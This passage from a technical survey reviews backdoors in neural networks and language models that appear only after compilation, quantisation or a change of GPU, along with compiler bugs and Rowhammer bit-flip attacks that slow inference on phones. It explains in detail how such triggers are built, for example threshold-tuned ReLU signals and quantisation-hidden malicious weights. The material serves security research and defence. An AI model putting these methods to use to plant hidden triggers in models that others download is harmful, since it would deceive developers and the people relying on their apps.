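The two formulas are mathematically equal, like a convolution before and after the compiler merges it with batch normalisation, but rounding can make their results differ slightly. If x is 2 and the compiler computes the 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding after every step gives about 0.40000001 for the original and about 0.40000004 for the fused version.

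Chen and colleagues define three levels of agreement between a model M and its compiled version C:

- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x.
- Decision equivalence: the scores may differ, but the class with the highest score is the same for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence: the class is the same for every input in a finite test set.

Researchers compiled three image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 random test images through each version. The scores differed in all 18 combinations but the labels matched, so the compilers achieved only observable decision equivalence, which is a weak guarantee. Even with no mismatches in 100 random images, the true mismatch rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, and an attacker does not choose images at random.

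The paper reports that the largest deviation in each combination was between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The smallest values are hard to explain, because neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The published table lists logarithms without giving their base, and if they are natural logarithms, the deviations were between about 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻³. The deviations did not change the label of any ordinary image in the test.

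### Turning a rounding difference into a wrong answer

In the attack, which Chen and colleagues call DcL-BD, the attacker publishes a trained model. A developer downloads it, checks it, compiles it with an unmodified compiler and puts it in an app. The attacker can then make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen by adding a trigger, a small patch in the corner of an image.

The attack splits the model in two at its first activation layer, such as a ReLU. If a value entering the ReLU is −0.00000001 in the original model and 0.00000002 in the compiled one, the ReLU outputs zero in the original and 0.00000002 in the compiled model. The attacker can train the later layers to react to that small nonzero value.

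The attacker must first make the values fall on opposite sides of zero. They design the trigger to push some outputs of the model's first part higher than clean images do. Then they run clean and triggered images through both versions of that part and look for a threshold that, as far as possible, only triggered images in the compiled version exceed. They build this threshold into the layer's biases, which blocks the signal in the other cases. Finally, they train the rest of the model to give the attacker's label when the signal is present and the correct label when it is not. They use the original model in place of the compiled program for this training because the compiled program cannot provide the necessary gradients.

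The threshold makes the backdoor depend on the compiler. When Chen and colleagues left the threshold out, the trigger worked on about 66 per cent of images both before and after compilation.

### What the tests found

The main tests used six image classifiers, with 0.65 million to 21 million parameters, and the same three compilers. The tests ran on the same two processors as the preliminary study, an Intel Xeon server CPU and an Nvidia RTX 6000, a desktop-class GPU. They did not include phones, although the attack scenario includes developers who compile models for mobile devices.

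Before compilation, the trigger lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the models assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class about as often as chance would predict. Four backdoor detectors gave these models scores similar to those of clean models. This was expected, because the detectors examined only the uncompiled version, where the trigger has almost no effect.

After compilation, the trigger succeeded on 96.6 to 100 per cent of images, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 100 per cent. The original and compiled models gave the same label to at least 99.9 per cent of clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor even if the developer ran it on the compiled model.

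An attacker may not know which compiler the developer will use. The trigger for a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on the CPU worked every time with all the other combinations of compiler and processor, but other models transferred less reliably. Chen and colleagues also built one small classifier to respond to its trigger only with torch.compile on the GPU. The trigger succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with that combination and no more often than chance with the other five. If an attacker could do the same with phone compilers, a model might pass a developer's tests on one phone and misbehave on another.

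The method also worked with two other compilers, TensorRT and IREE, and on two language models trained to classify text. It worked better with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, as expected for an attack that depends on rounding.

### Triggers in models nobody tampered with

Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. They altered images until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compiling the model with torch.compile changed the label. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values as long as compiling still changed the label more than 80 per cent of the time. The remaining pixels were the trigger.

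Chen and colleagues found triggers in 31 of the models. The models studied included Microsoft's ResNet-50, which had more than 220 million downloads. These triggers are much less useful to an attacker than deliberately planted ones. Chen and colleagues describe them as relatively large, and one example could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of the image if it was the common size of 224 by 224. The search also starts from an image that the model can barely classify, so the label switches between two nearly tied classes and the attacker can't choose any class they like.

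### Language models and different chips

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the model is run with optimisation. They find the values inside the model that change most under optimisation, then edit a small part of one layer to enlarge the difference. The scores for the benign and malicious answers are nearly the same in optimised and unoptimised runs until about that layer, then diverge.

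Training a model directly, without this amplification, worked less well. With code generated by torch.compile, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the full method. The directly trained models also misbehaved more often without optimisation, which made the attack easier to detect.

The attack seems to succeed more often when the numerical change is larger. Across all of Wang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate was 95.4 per cent with 8-bit quantisation and 85.1 per cent with torch.compile, but only 61.7 per cent with CUDA Graphs, which mainly change how a GPU launches its kernels. The rate fell to 55.3 per cent when they moved models prepared for torch.compile to vLLM, a popular server runtime.

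A model can also be built to behave differently depending only on the processor that runs it. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia GPUs add up the same 10,000 numbers, whose exact total is 1. An A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905, because they group the additions differently. The researchers altered image classifiers so that a chosen photograph got different labels on different GPUs, with nothing added to the photograph. With 32-bit numbers, this worked at least 94 per cent of the time, except where two devices gave exactly the same results. But each photograph needed its own alteration, and the attack became unreliable with more than four photographs.

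Phones use a much wider range of processors than the five GPU set-ups in that study. This variety may give an attacker more differences to exploit, or it may make any one difference harder to rely on. No one seems to have tested such a backdoor on phone chips.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation changes a model's weights far more than reordering additions does, and it does so predictably. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with

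ŵ = s · round(w/s)

where s is the step between allowed values. With a step of 0.01, every weight between 0.035 and 0.045 becomes 0.04. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantised model.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a malicious model inside a harmless one. The attacker trains a malicious model and calculates the range within which each weight can move without changing its quantised value. They then retrain the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range. Quantising the retrained model gives exactly the same weights as quantising the malicious one. The attacker has no such guarantee with a compiler backdoor, because they have to find values that happen to fall on the right side of a threshold.

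The study tested two translation models on military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, neither model confused friendly and enemy forces. After quantisation, the models swapped the two in up to 85 per cent of messages. The messages were synthetic, which Dardini and colleagues acknowledge may have made the attack easier to learn. How well a backdoor survived a different quantisation method depended on the method and the model as well as the number of bits.

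Researchers have known about this type of attack since at least 2021. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that stays dormant in the full-precision model and activates when a developer quantises the model for a small device. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a trigger worked on 9 to 29 per cent of small photographs before quantisation and on 96 to 100 per cent after quantisation to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a repeat of the attack with a success rate above 90 per cent at 8 bits, the precision used in the phone CPU and NPU runs described earlier.

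The hidden behaviour can be a refusal to answer rather than a wrong label. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), full-precision language models refused fewer than 2.3 per cent of requests, while their quantised versions refused up to 39.1 per cent.

These attacks are probably a more serious concern for phones than attacks based on rounding alone, because developers often quantise models to fit them on a phone or run them on its NPU, and quantisation causes a much larger numerical change. Developers can't avoid the problem by quantising the model themselves, since the attacker has already built the effect into the weights.

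### Defences and their limits

Retraining on clean data helps, but the size of the effect varied between studies. Chen and colleagues retrained three of their image classifiers, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 per cent to 24, 18 and 5 per cent. Chance would give about 10, 10 and 1 per cent. Accidental triggers also remained in all three. Wang and colleagues cut the success rate to 2 per cent or less in language models by retraining the later layers on a small trusted dataset. The models, tasks and attacks all differed, so it isn't clear which result would apply to a phone model.

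Other defences were less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding noise to the input lowered the attack's average success rate from 85 to 47 per cent, but barely affected one model. Higher precision lowered the rate only to 77 per cent, but made the backdoor easier to notice because the models often gave the attacker's answer even without optimisation.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains why more precision can't remove the problem entirely. In ordinary language models, the share of word choices that a rounding difference can flip is roughly proportional to the size of the difference, so ten times the precision still leaves about a tenth as many flips. An attacker can also create near-ties on purpose, as Möller and colleagues did with 32-bit numbers.

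Exact integer arithmetic removes the differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical choices inside a model on every system tested with the same settings. Another approach is to make floating-point kernels always add in the same order, but they then can't use the fastest method for each situation. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), a setting of this kind reduced throughput in one server runtime by up to 52 per cent. On a phone, a similar slowdown could slow inference more than the attack it prevents.

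Formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) doesn't yet solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues note that existing tools for machine-learning compilers cover a limited set of transformations and look for logical errors, which don't include rounding differences.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) suggests comparing the weights before and after quantisation and looking for unusually large changes. That paper deals with an attacker who controls the quantisation step. The check would probably miss the attack by Dardini and colleagues, in which every weight moves only as far as normal rounding would move it.

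### From wrong answers to higher cost

All of these attacks change a model's output. To raise inference cost in the same way, an attacker would need a model in which compilation changes a value that controls a branch, and that branch determines how much computation the model performs.

There is good evidence that compilation changes the values a model computes, at least on server CPUs and desktop GPUs. It should do the same on phones, because their compilers also fuse operators and merge constants, but none of these studies measured the effect on phones. If the developer also quantises the model, the change is certain and much larger.

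Such a value could plausibly control a branch, but there is less evidence for this. The most likely case is the early exit mentioned earlier, when its score is close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues used a rounding difference to determine which label had the highest score, which is also a comparison between numbers. No one seems to have done this with an exit threshold.

A related change can happen by accident in mixture-of-experts large language models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* notes that when two experts have nearly equal scores, floating-point rounding can change which one the model uses. The number of experts used normally stays the same, so the amount of arithmetic does too. On a device that keeps only some experts in memory, using a different expert might add loading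 time, but this is speculation.

It is well established that a branch can control how much computation a network does. DeepSloth showed this with altered images, and *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed it with EfficFrog, a backdoor that makes every exit uncertain when an image contains a trigger. EfficFrog made networks more than three times less efficient on triggered images and left clean images almost unaffected. On a Samsung Galaxy S9+, triggered images drained the battery faster than the same number of clean ones. However, this backdoor is already active before compilation, so it does not show that a compiler can switch one on.

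In the small classifier with an exit after its first convolution, an image that leaves at the exit takes 14,192 multiplications, while one that continues takes 180,240, including the 80 at the exit. If an image's score were just above the threshold before compilation and just below it afterwards, the compiled model would do 12.7 times as many multiplications for that image. The average increase over many images would depend on how many the attacker could push across the threshold.

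### Accidental changes in output length

Language models provide the closest thing to direct evidence, because every token they generate affects when they stop. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran unmodified models on server GPUs with random sampling turned off, varying only the type and number of GPUs and the number of prompts processed together. They used three number formats, of which bfloat16 is the least precise. The table shows the average standard deviation, in tokens, of the length of answers to the same competition maths problem across 12 set-ups.

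| Model | bfloat16 | 16-bit float | 32-bit float |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 211 | 48 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes out long reasoning before it answers, which gives small differences more time to grow. Rounding can therefore change how much computation a model does, even without an attacker. But a standard deviation measures spread in both directions, and some of the answers became shorter.

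*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared inference engines on the same GPU and found a similar difference of over 9,000 tokens with the same DeepSeek model, but there the answers were shorter on average than with the reference software. The study attributes differences between engines partly to their default settings, so rounding may not explain all of this difference. To raise inference cost, an attacker would need to make the answers consistently longer.

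Researchers have also built backdoors that make a model's outputs longer, but without a compilation trigger. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), adding a single poisoned example to a model's training data made it repeat itself up to its limit of about 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before. Other backdoors are activated by compilation or quantisation, but apparently no published model combines that trigger with longer outputs.

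Two other attacks are similar but work differently. QuantAttack, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues include in their survey, undermines the resource savings from quantisation, but it does so through the model's input. *Mind Your Heart* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that stays inactive in an ordinary network until someone converts the network into one with early exits. This conversion is also meant to save computation, but it changes the network's design and is not compilation.

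### What an experiment would need to show

Hiding a slowdown until after compilation may be less useful to an attacker than hiding a wrong answer. Developers have good reason to time the compiled model on a phone before releasing it, and they would notice if every run were slow. The attack would make more sense if the slowdown appeared only with a trigger, or only on phones the developer had not tested.

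To test the idea, researchers could take a classifier with early exits and make two versions, one clean and one prepared for a particular phone compiler. They would run both on the same images, with and without a trigger. Before compilation, they would record which exit each image used rather than running time, because desktop and phone times are not comparable. After compilation, they would record the exits again, along with time and energy use on the phone.

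The attack would count as successful if the clean and prepared versions used the same exits before compilation, but the prepared version used later exits on the phone and took more time or energy. The researchers would use the clean version to measure how often compilation changes an exit by accident. If the phone needed a quantised model, they would also have to run that model before compiling it to tell whether quantisation or the compiler's own changes caused the slowdown.

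## Compiler bugs, runtime bugs and bit flips

The attacks described so far work even if the compiler has no bugs, but a bug can slow a model too. Researchers have found hundreds of bugs in deep learning compilers, but most of their studies looked only for crashes and wrong answers, so they reveal little about how often a compiler produces correct but slow code. An attacker can also slow a model by changing a single bit in memory. Researchers have demonstrated this on a desktop machine but apparently not on a phone.

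### Which failures raise inference cost

A crash ends the run early, so it adds work only if the app then loads the model again. If the compiler crashes on the developer's computer, the compiled model never reaches a phone. A wrong result normally takes as long to compute as a right one, unless the wrong value determines which branch runs or how much text the model generates.

Some compiler bugs produce slow code that gives the right answer but does unnecessary work on every run. *An Empirical Study on Common Bugs in Deep Learning Compilers* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) mentions a case in Glow, a compiler from Facebook. A transpose rearranges an array's dimensions, and a compiler can usually merge two in a row into one. Glow failed to optimise some of these pairs, so the compiled model presumably rearranged the data twice.

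A hang is a run that never finishes, so the time and energy it uses depend on when something stops it. The invented model from earlier needs 20 milliseconds and 60 millijoules on an NPU. If a bug makes it loop on the CPU at 2 watts until the phone closes the app after five seconds, the run uses 10 joules. The amplification factor is 250 for latency and about 167 for energy.

A model-level attacker could cause a hang if the runtime uses a number from the model file without checking it. Suppose the file sets the step size a kernel uses to move through an array. With a step of zero, the kernel would stay at the same position forever, even if the file and its arrays were of ordinary size. A simple fix is for the runtime to check the step size and reject the model if it is zero. But an app that includes its own copy of the runtime keeps the bug until the developer updates the app.

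The compiler can hang too. *TorchProbe* (2023) describes 20 bugs that a testing tool found within a month, 17 in PyTorch and three in Triton, the compiler PyTorch uses to produce GPU code. One of the Triton bugs made compilation run forever. A developer would notice this before shipping anything. But if a phone compiled the model when the app loaded it, a similar bug could stop the app from ever becoming ready. This is an inference, since Triton is not a phone compiler.

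### Why slow code is hard to detect

A crash is obvious, and a tester can find a wrong answer by running the same input through the original and compiled models. Slow code passes both checks. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines a bug as a flaw that keeps software from meeting its expected requirements or specifications. By this definition, a tester must decide how fast code should be before calling it too slow, and the original model does not specify that speed.

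Comparing the compiled model's speed with the uncompiled model's catches only severe slowdowns. In the desktop GPU test described earlier, compilation cut the running time of a chain of simple operators from 1.101 to 0.134 milliseconds. If a bug blocked part of the fusion and the compiled chain took 0.4 milliseconds, it would take about three times as long as it should. It would still pass the comparison because it would be almost three times as fast as the uncompiled version.

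The tester could compare the code's speed with that of code from an older version of the compiler, but this reveals only slowdowns introduced since that version. Comparing with a different compiler is also unreliable, because a difference in speed is not necessarily due to a bug. For example, LiteRT was 24 times slower than ExecuTorch on the vision transformer described earlier, mainly because of a gap in operator support.

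Running times also vary with the phone's temperature and with whatever else is running. Testers can set a fixed tolerance for differences in a model's outputs. In *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a possible bug only if two outputs differ by more than 0.001, which allows for ordinary rounding. A tolerance for running time would have to be different for every model and device.

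Compiler testing tools can miss a slowdown because their test models are small. The tools generate thousands of random graphs and keep them small so that they run quickly. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma et al., 2026) limits arrays to four dimensions and 32 values along each one. With arrays this small, starting a kernel may take longer than its arithmetic, so a badly optimised kernel could seem to run at normal speed.

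### What developers and users reported

Du and colleagues collected 2,717 closed reports about five compilers, including TVM and Glow, from 2017 to 2021. By the published percentages, about 670 reports, or a quarter, described real bugs. The rest were questions, feature requests and the like.

The study's categories mix slow-code bugs with other problems, so we can't use it to count them. Performance degradation counts as a "warning style error", along with memory leaks, unnecessary warnings and outdated documentation. A graph that the compiler failed to optimise counts as wrong output, even if it computes the correct results.

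Some of the individual reports are relevant to phones. TVM gave incorrect results on mobile GPUs through Vulkan, a common interface for programming them. The set-up program of another compiler, PlaidML, detected a computer's CPU but not its GPU. A model set up this way would run on the CPU and might be much slower, as it would after CPU fallback, but its answers could still be correct.

More recent studies concentrate on PyTorch. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, started with 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned torch.compile. They discarded 1,329 that described other problems, such as crashes or memory leaks, and any remaining reports of slow code would have been among these. They ended up with 116 bugs that made a compiled model give wrong answers without an error message.

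They also examined 296 PyTorch issues that developers had marked as high priority over one year. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, including 57 about wrong answers and 58 about crashes (calculated from the published percentages). That leaves at most 23 for slow code and all other symptoms. Slow-code bugs may be rare, or users may seldom notice and report them. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

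Apart from the seven timeouts mentioned earlier, the TorchDynamo bugs that Yuan and colleagues studied were 88 crashes and 28 inconsistent results.

Yuan and colleagues also describe how this compiler can lose speed without giving a wrong answer. When TorchDynamo reaches Python code it can't handle, it breaks the graph, compiles the part captured so far and returns to ordinary Python. A bug that caused unnecessary breaks would leave more of the model uncompiled and prevent fusion across each break. Twenty-four bugs in the study involved graph breaks, but the sample leaves out performance discussions, so these bugs had symptoms more visible than a slowdown.

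### What automated testing found

Fuzzing means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. For a deep learning compiler, each input is a small model. A randomly generated model often fails to trigger the optimisation that contains a bug. For example, the compiler can fuse an addition with a ReLU only if the graph contains those two operators in the right arrangement. NNSmith, an established fuzzer, reached less than a quarter of the branches in TVM's optimisation code in 12 hours.

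Shen and colleagues addressed this with OATest, a tool that extracts graph structures from the tests compiler developers write for their own optimisations. It inserts these structures into randomly generated graphs and repairs the connections so that the result is a valid model. The researchers obtained 942 structures for TVM and 2,116 for ONNX Runtime.

OATest ran for two weeks on each compiler and found 56 new bugs, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of them and fixed 24. Of the confirmed bugs, 33 were in optimisations. In a shorter comparison, OATest found 42 bugs, NNSmith found five and WhiteFox found four. WhiteFox is a fuzzer that uses a language model to read the compiler's source code and work out what triggers each optimisation. More than half of its test models were invalid, so the compiler rejected them before optimising anything.

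All the confirmed OATest bugs were crashes or inconsistencies, because the tool checks only for those. The table shows how the choice of symptoms affected the samples in three of these studies.

| Study | Bugs | Crashes | Wrong or inconsistent results | Timeouts | Slow code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 | 88 | 28 | 7 | Excluded |
| Li and colleagues | 116 | Excluded | 116 | Excluded | Excluded |
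| Shen and colleagues | 42 confirmed | 36 | 6 | Not checked | Not checked |

Fuzzers that look for wrong outputs also miss many known bugs. Li and colleagues tested five leading fuzzers on a benchmark of silent PyTorch bugs. Together, the fuzzers detected only 33.8 per cent of the bugs, and none of those in how the compiler builds the graph. Li and colleagues then used a language model to modify existing tests to resemble past bugs, and found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

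A few bugs can cause many crash reports. When Feng and colleagues ran another fuzzer on ONNX Runtime, 10,000 generated models produced 276 crash reports, which came from only two distinct defects. One defect, a missing version of an operator, caused 272 of the reports. Their own tool, Reprise, keeps a list of known defects and changes any part of a new model that would trigger one again. On TVM, this reduced crash reports from 254 to 25, though they ran each set-up only once. Reprise found 25 new bugs in TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, of which developers have fixed seven and confirmed another 12. Reprise, too, checks only for crashes and differing results.

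Zhang and colleagues surveyed testing methods for deep learning libraries and found that researchers concentrate on crashes and numerical errors and rarely look for performance bugs. They also found few studies of security vulnerabilities.

OATest could be adapted to search for slow code without timing it. It already generates models that should trigger a particular optimisation, so a tester could check whether the compiler applied it, for example by counting the kernels in the compiled model. If the compiler should fuse an addition and a ReLU into one kernel but produces two, it has missed the optimisation, however fast the test machine is. Shen and colleagues did not try this. The check would miss a kernel that the compiler fused correctly but implemented inefficiently.

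It is unclear how many of the bugs that fuzzers found affect phones. ONNX Runtime and TVM can both run models on phones, but Shen and colleagues tested them on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and Nvidia GPUs. A bug in a graph optimisation could affect any target, while one in the code for Nvidia GPUs would not affect a phone.

### Bit flips in compiled models

Software can also misbehave when the memory that holds it changes. A common type of memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it regularly. Reading one row of memory cells repeatedly can make the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, until some bits change before the next refresh. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an ordinary program alter memory that the operating system doesn't allow it to write to.

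Earlier bit-flip attacks on neural networks mostly changed the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, changed the machine code instead. TVM and Glow turn a model's structure into code that computes its layers, so a flipped bit can make the program read the wrong data or skip a calculation. Chen and colleagues examined 16 compiled models and found an average of about 17,000 vulnerable bits in the code of each. They called a bit vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to guessing or badly distorted an image generator's output.

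The attacker does not need to know the weights, because models with the same structure have very similar code. The attacker can train and compile several copies and look for bits vulnerable in all of them. About 70 per cent of the bits chosen this way were also vulnerable in the victim's model, compared with 2 per cent of randomly chosen bits. In tests with real memory, the attack needed an average of 1.4 bit flips.

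Turning off fusion and other optimisations raised the number of vulnerable bits in one compiled ResNet50 from 8,091 to 27,328, mainly because the code became 2.6 times as large. Quantisation makes attacks on weights harder, but it gave little protection against attacks on the compiled code, which needed only 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average for quantised models.

Chen and colleagues judged the attack by the quality of the model's output, not by time or energy. They ran it on a machine with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and DDR4 memory. A bit flip could conceivably make inference take more time or energy, by making a loop repeat too many times, for example, but they would have counted such a bit only if it also spoiled the output. In 22 of the 60 cases they analysed by hand, the flip broke a condition in the program so that it skipped part of the calculation, which is more likely to shorten a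 run than to lengthen it.

*JITterFlip*, the attack on PyTorch's compiler mentioned earlier, was designed partly to raise inference cost, and Wang and colleagues measured its effect. A single bit flip can reverse the decision to reuse compiled code, because "jump if this is true" and "jump if this is false" can differ by one bit in machine code. The attack doesn't change the weights or the GPU's kernels.

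Wang and colleagues found 36,861 conditional branches in the relevant parts of the compiler and ranked them by how closely they seemed to control such decisions. They tested the 20 that looked most likely to cause a slowdown, and ten at least doubled the response time of one or more language models. None of the branches in three random samples of 20 did so. The successful flips multiplied response time by factors of 2 to 182, and five of them worked on all four models. For this part of the study, they injected the faults directly on a server.

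The full Rowhammer attack, which caused the roughly hundredfold slowdowns reported earlier, ran on a machine with an Intel Core i3-10100 processor, an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU and memory without error correction. Under attack, one of the four models, Qwen3-8B, needed about 3.3 seconds per token. Wang and colleagues did not report energy use. If the GPU was idle for much of each slowed run, energy may have risen by a smaller factor than latency.

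Wang and colleagues tested two weight-protecting defences on a smaller version of Qwen3, but the flip still made the model 184 to 206 times slower. Checking the model's answers would not reveal the attack, and inspecting the program's file on disk probably wouldn't either, since the change exists only in memory.

Either attack would require a program running on the phone, such as a malicious app, and memory susceptible to Rowhammer. *JITterFlip* also needs a runtime that repeatedly chooses between compiled code and a slower alternative. A model that ExecuTorch has compiled in advance follows a fixed list of instructions, so it lacks that target. The attack by Chen and colleagues depends less on the runtime, because a phone's CPU kernels are also machine code in memory, but its demonstrated effect is to ruin the model's answers.

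## Effects on the phone and defences

Tripling a compiled model's running time can make one app unusable and go unnoticed in another. The effect depends on what else the app does, how often it runs the model, and how much heat and battery drain the phone can tolerate.

### From a slower model to a slower task

Suppose a model accounts for 30 per cent of the time an app needs for a task. If an attack makes the model three times slower, the task takes 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as long. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives the general rule. If one stage normally takes a share f of the total time, and an attack multiplies that stage's time by A, then

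slowdown of the whole task = 1 + f(A − 1)

The rule assumes that the stages run one after another. If some of them overlap, the slowdown is smaller.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on the camera software of self-driving cars. One stage detects objects in each frame, and a tracker matches them to objects from earlier frames. The tracker keeps an object on its list for some time after it disappears, in case something is briefly blocking the view. The attack makes false objects appear in one part of the picture after another, so the list grows and the tracker has to compare new detections with more objects.

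In tests on desktop GPUs, tracking time increased 453.8-fold on average, but the time for the whole pipeline increased only 28.4-fold. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that tracking normally takes about 6 per cent of the pipeline's total time. The share varied widely between systems. In one test, a 2,648-fold increase in tracking time slowed the pipeline 51-fold. In another, where tracking made up a much larger part of the work, a 52-fold increase slowed the pipeline 23-fold.

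A slower task does little harm if the app has time to spare. If the task normally takes a time T and must finish within D, Gu and colleagues calculate that it will be late only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose the task in the first example takes 100 milliseconds and the app can wait for 150. The app will be late only if the model takes more than 2.67 times as long as usual. An attack that triples the model's time makes the app 10 milliseconds late. An attack that can at most double it, for example by disabling early exits that save half the work, cannot make this app late.

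The harm also depends on what the system does with a late result. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues' attack caused crashes in 95 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks on the detector alone. A phone app that sorts photos overnight could run many times slower without the user noticing, while a live camera effect would stutter.

### Battery drain depends on how often the model runs

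The hypothetical model from earlier used 60 millijoules per run on the NPU and 120 when an attack moved it to the CPU. A 5,000 mAh battery at 3.85 volts holds about 69,000 joules. If the app runs the model on 100 photos a day, the attack uses an extra 6 joules a day, or less than 0.01 per cent of the battery. If the app runs it on ten video frames a second for an hour, the attack raises the model's energy use from 3.1 to 6.2 per cent of the battery.

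When an app processes frames as fast as it can, the attack lowers its frame rate but does not shorten battery life. The NPU draws 3 watts and handles 50 frames a second, while the CPU draws 2 watts and handles about 17. Moving the work to the CPU drains the battery a third more slowly, even though each frame takes twice the energy. A battery test should therefore compare equal numbers of runs as well as equal lengths of time.

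Language models can drain a phone quickly without any attack. *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that 20 ordinary conversations used 6 to 25 per cent of the battery in less than 15 minutes on the Xiaomi 15 Pro, the Huawei Mate 40 Pro and the iPhone 12. At those rates a full battery would last roughly one to four hours. Power draw reached 8 to 10 watts, and the CPU could get as hot as 80°C.

### Heat

A phone has no fan, so it lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot (thermal throttling). The processor has its own temperature limit, but *EnerInfer* (2026) also recommends keeping the back of the phone below 42°C for the user's comfort.

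*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured throttling on two recent phones. On each phone, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40 per cent of its peak speed within three runs and settled at about 23.7 tokens a second. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15 per cent over the 20 runs and settled at about 10 tokens a second. The iPhone's 819-token essay took about 35 seconds to write when the phone was hot, compared with about 21 seconds at peak speed.

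Heat alone thus made the iPhone about 1.7 times slower. Someone who compared a normal run on a cool phone with an attacked run on a hot one could mistake this slowdown for the effect of a successful attack. But throttling can also make a real attack worse. If a model's normal workload leaves the phone cool, and an attack triples the work and heats the phone until it loses 40 per cent of its speed, each run takes five times as long (3/0.6). The phone would also stay slow for a while after the attack stopped. This last point is an inference from tests under ordinary load, as no one seems to have measured how a phone recovers from an energy-latency attack.

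The effect on energy is harder to predict, because a lower clock speed reduces power but makes the run longer. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* that a hot processor also leaks more current, so some of the energy is wasted.

Heat can also affect other apps. *ThermE* (2026) studied chips for small devices and found that the CPU and GPU affect each other's temperature because they share cooling. The chip's built-in throttling started only after most of the thermal headroom was gone, and then cut the clock speed in stages. A model forced onto the CPU might therefore slow a game's graphics on the same phone, though the study did not test this.

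### Why an attack may not carry over to another phone

Each attack in the earlier sections depends on a particular property of the phone, such as a processor that skips zeros or a delegate that lacks a certain operator. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say that energy-latency attacks in general depend heavily on the model's architecture, the processing pipeline and the execution environment.

The best measurements of this variation come from Nvidia Jetson boards rather than phones. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack called Overload on object detectors. A detector proposes many boxes that might contain an object, and a filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes boxes that overlap too much with a better one. Overload alters the image so that the detector proposes far more boxes for NMS to filter. The table shows the time per image in milliseconds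 for two versions of the YOLO detector.

| Detector | Board | Runtime | Normal | Attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Orin NX | ONNX Runtime | 30.3 | 100.8 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv5s | Orin NX | TensorRT | 19.2 | 87.7 | 4.6 |
| YOLOv5s | Xavier NX | ONNX Runtime | 57.7 | 447.2 | 7.8 |
| YOLOv5s | Xavier NX | TensorRT | 30.8 | 418.5 | 13.6 |
| YOLOv8s | Orin NX | TensorRT | 18.2 | 21.7 | 1.2 |
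| YOLOv8s | Xavier NX | TensorRT | 42.2 | 45.7 | 1.1 |

The attack added about 70 milliseconds to YOLOv5s on the Orin board and 390 on the older Xavier, with little difference between runtimes. It barely slowed YOLOv8s on either board. The researchers had compiled only the neural network, so TensorRT sped up the network but not the filter. This shortened the normal run and raised the amplification factor. A better compiler can therefore make a system look more vulnerable even if the attack adds no more time.

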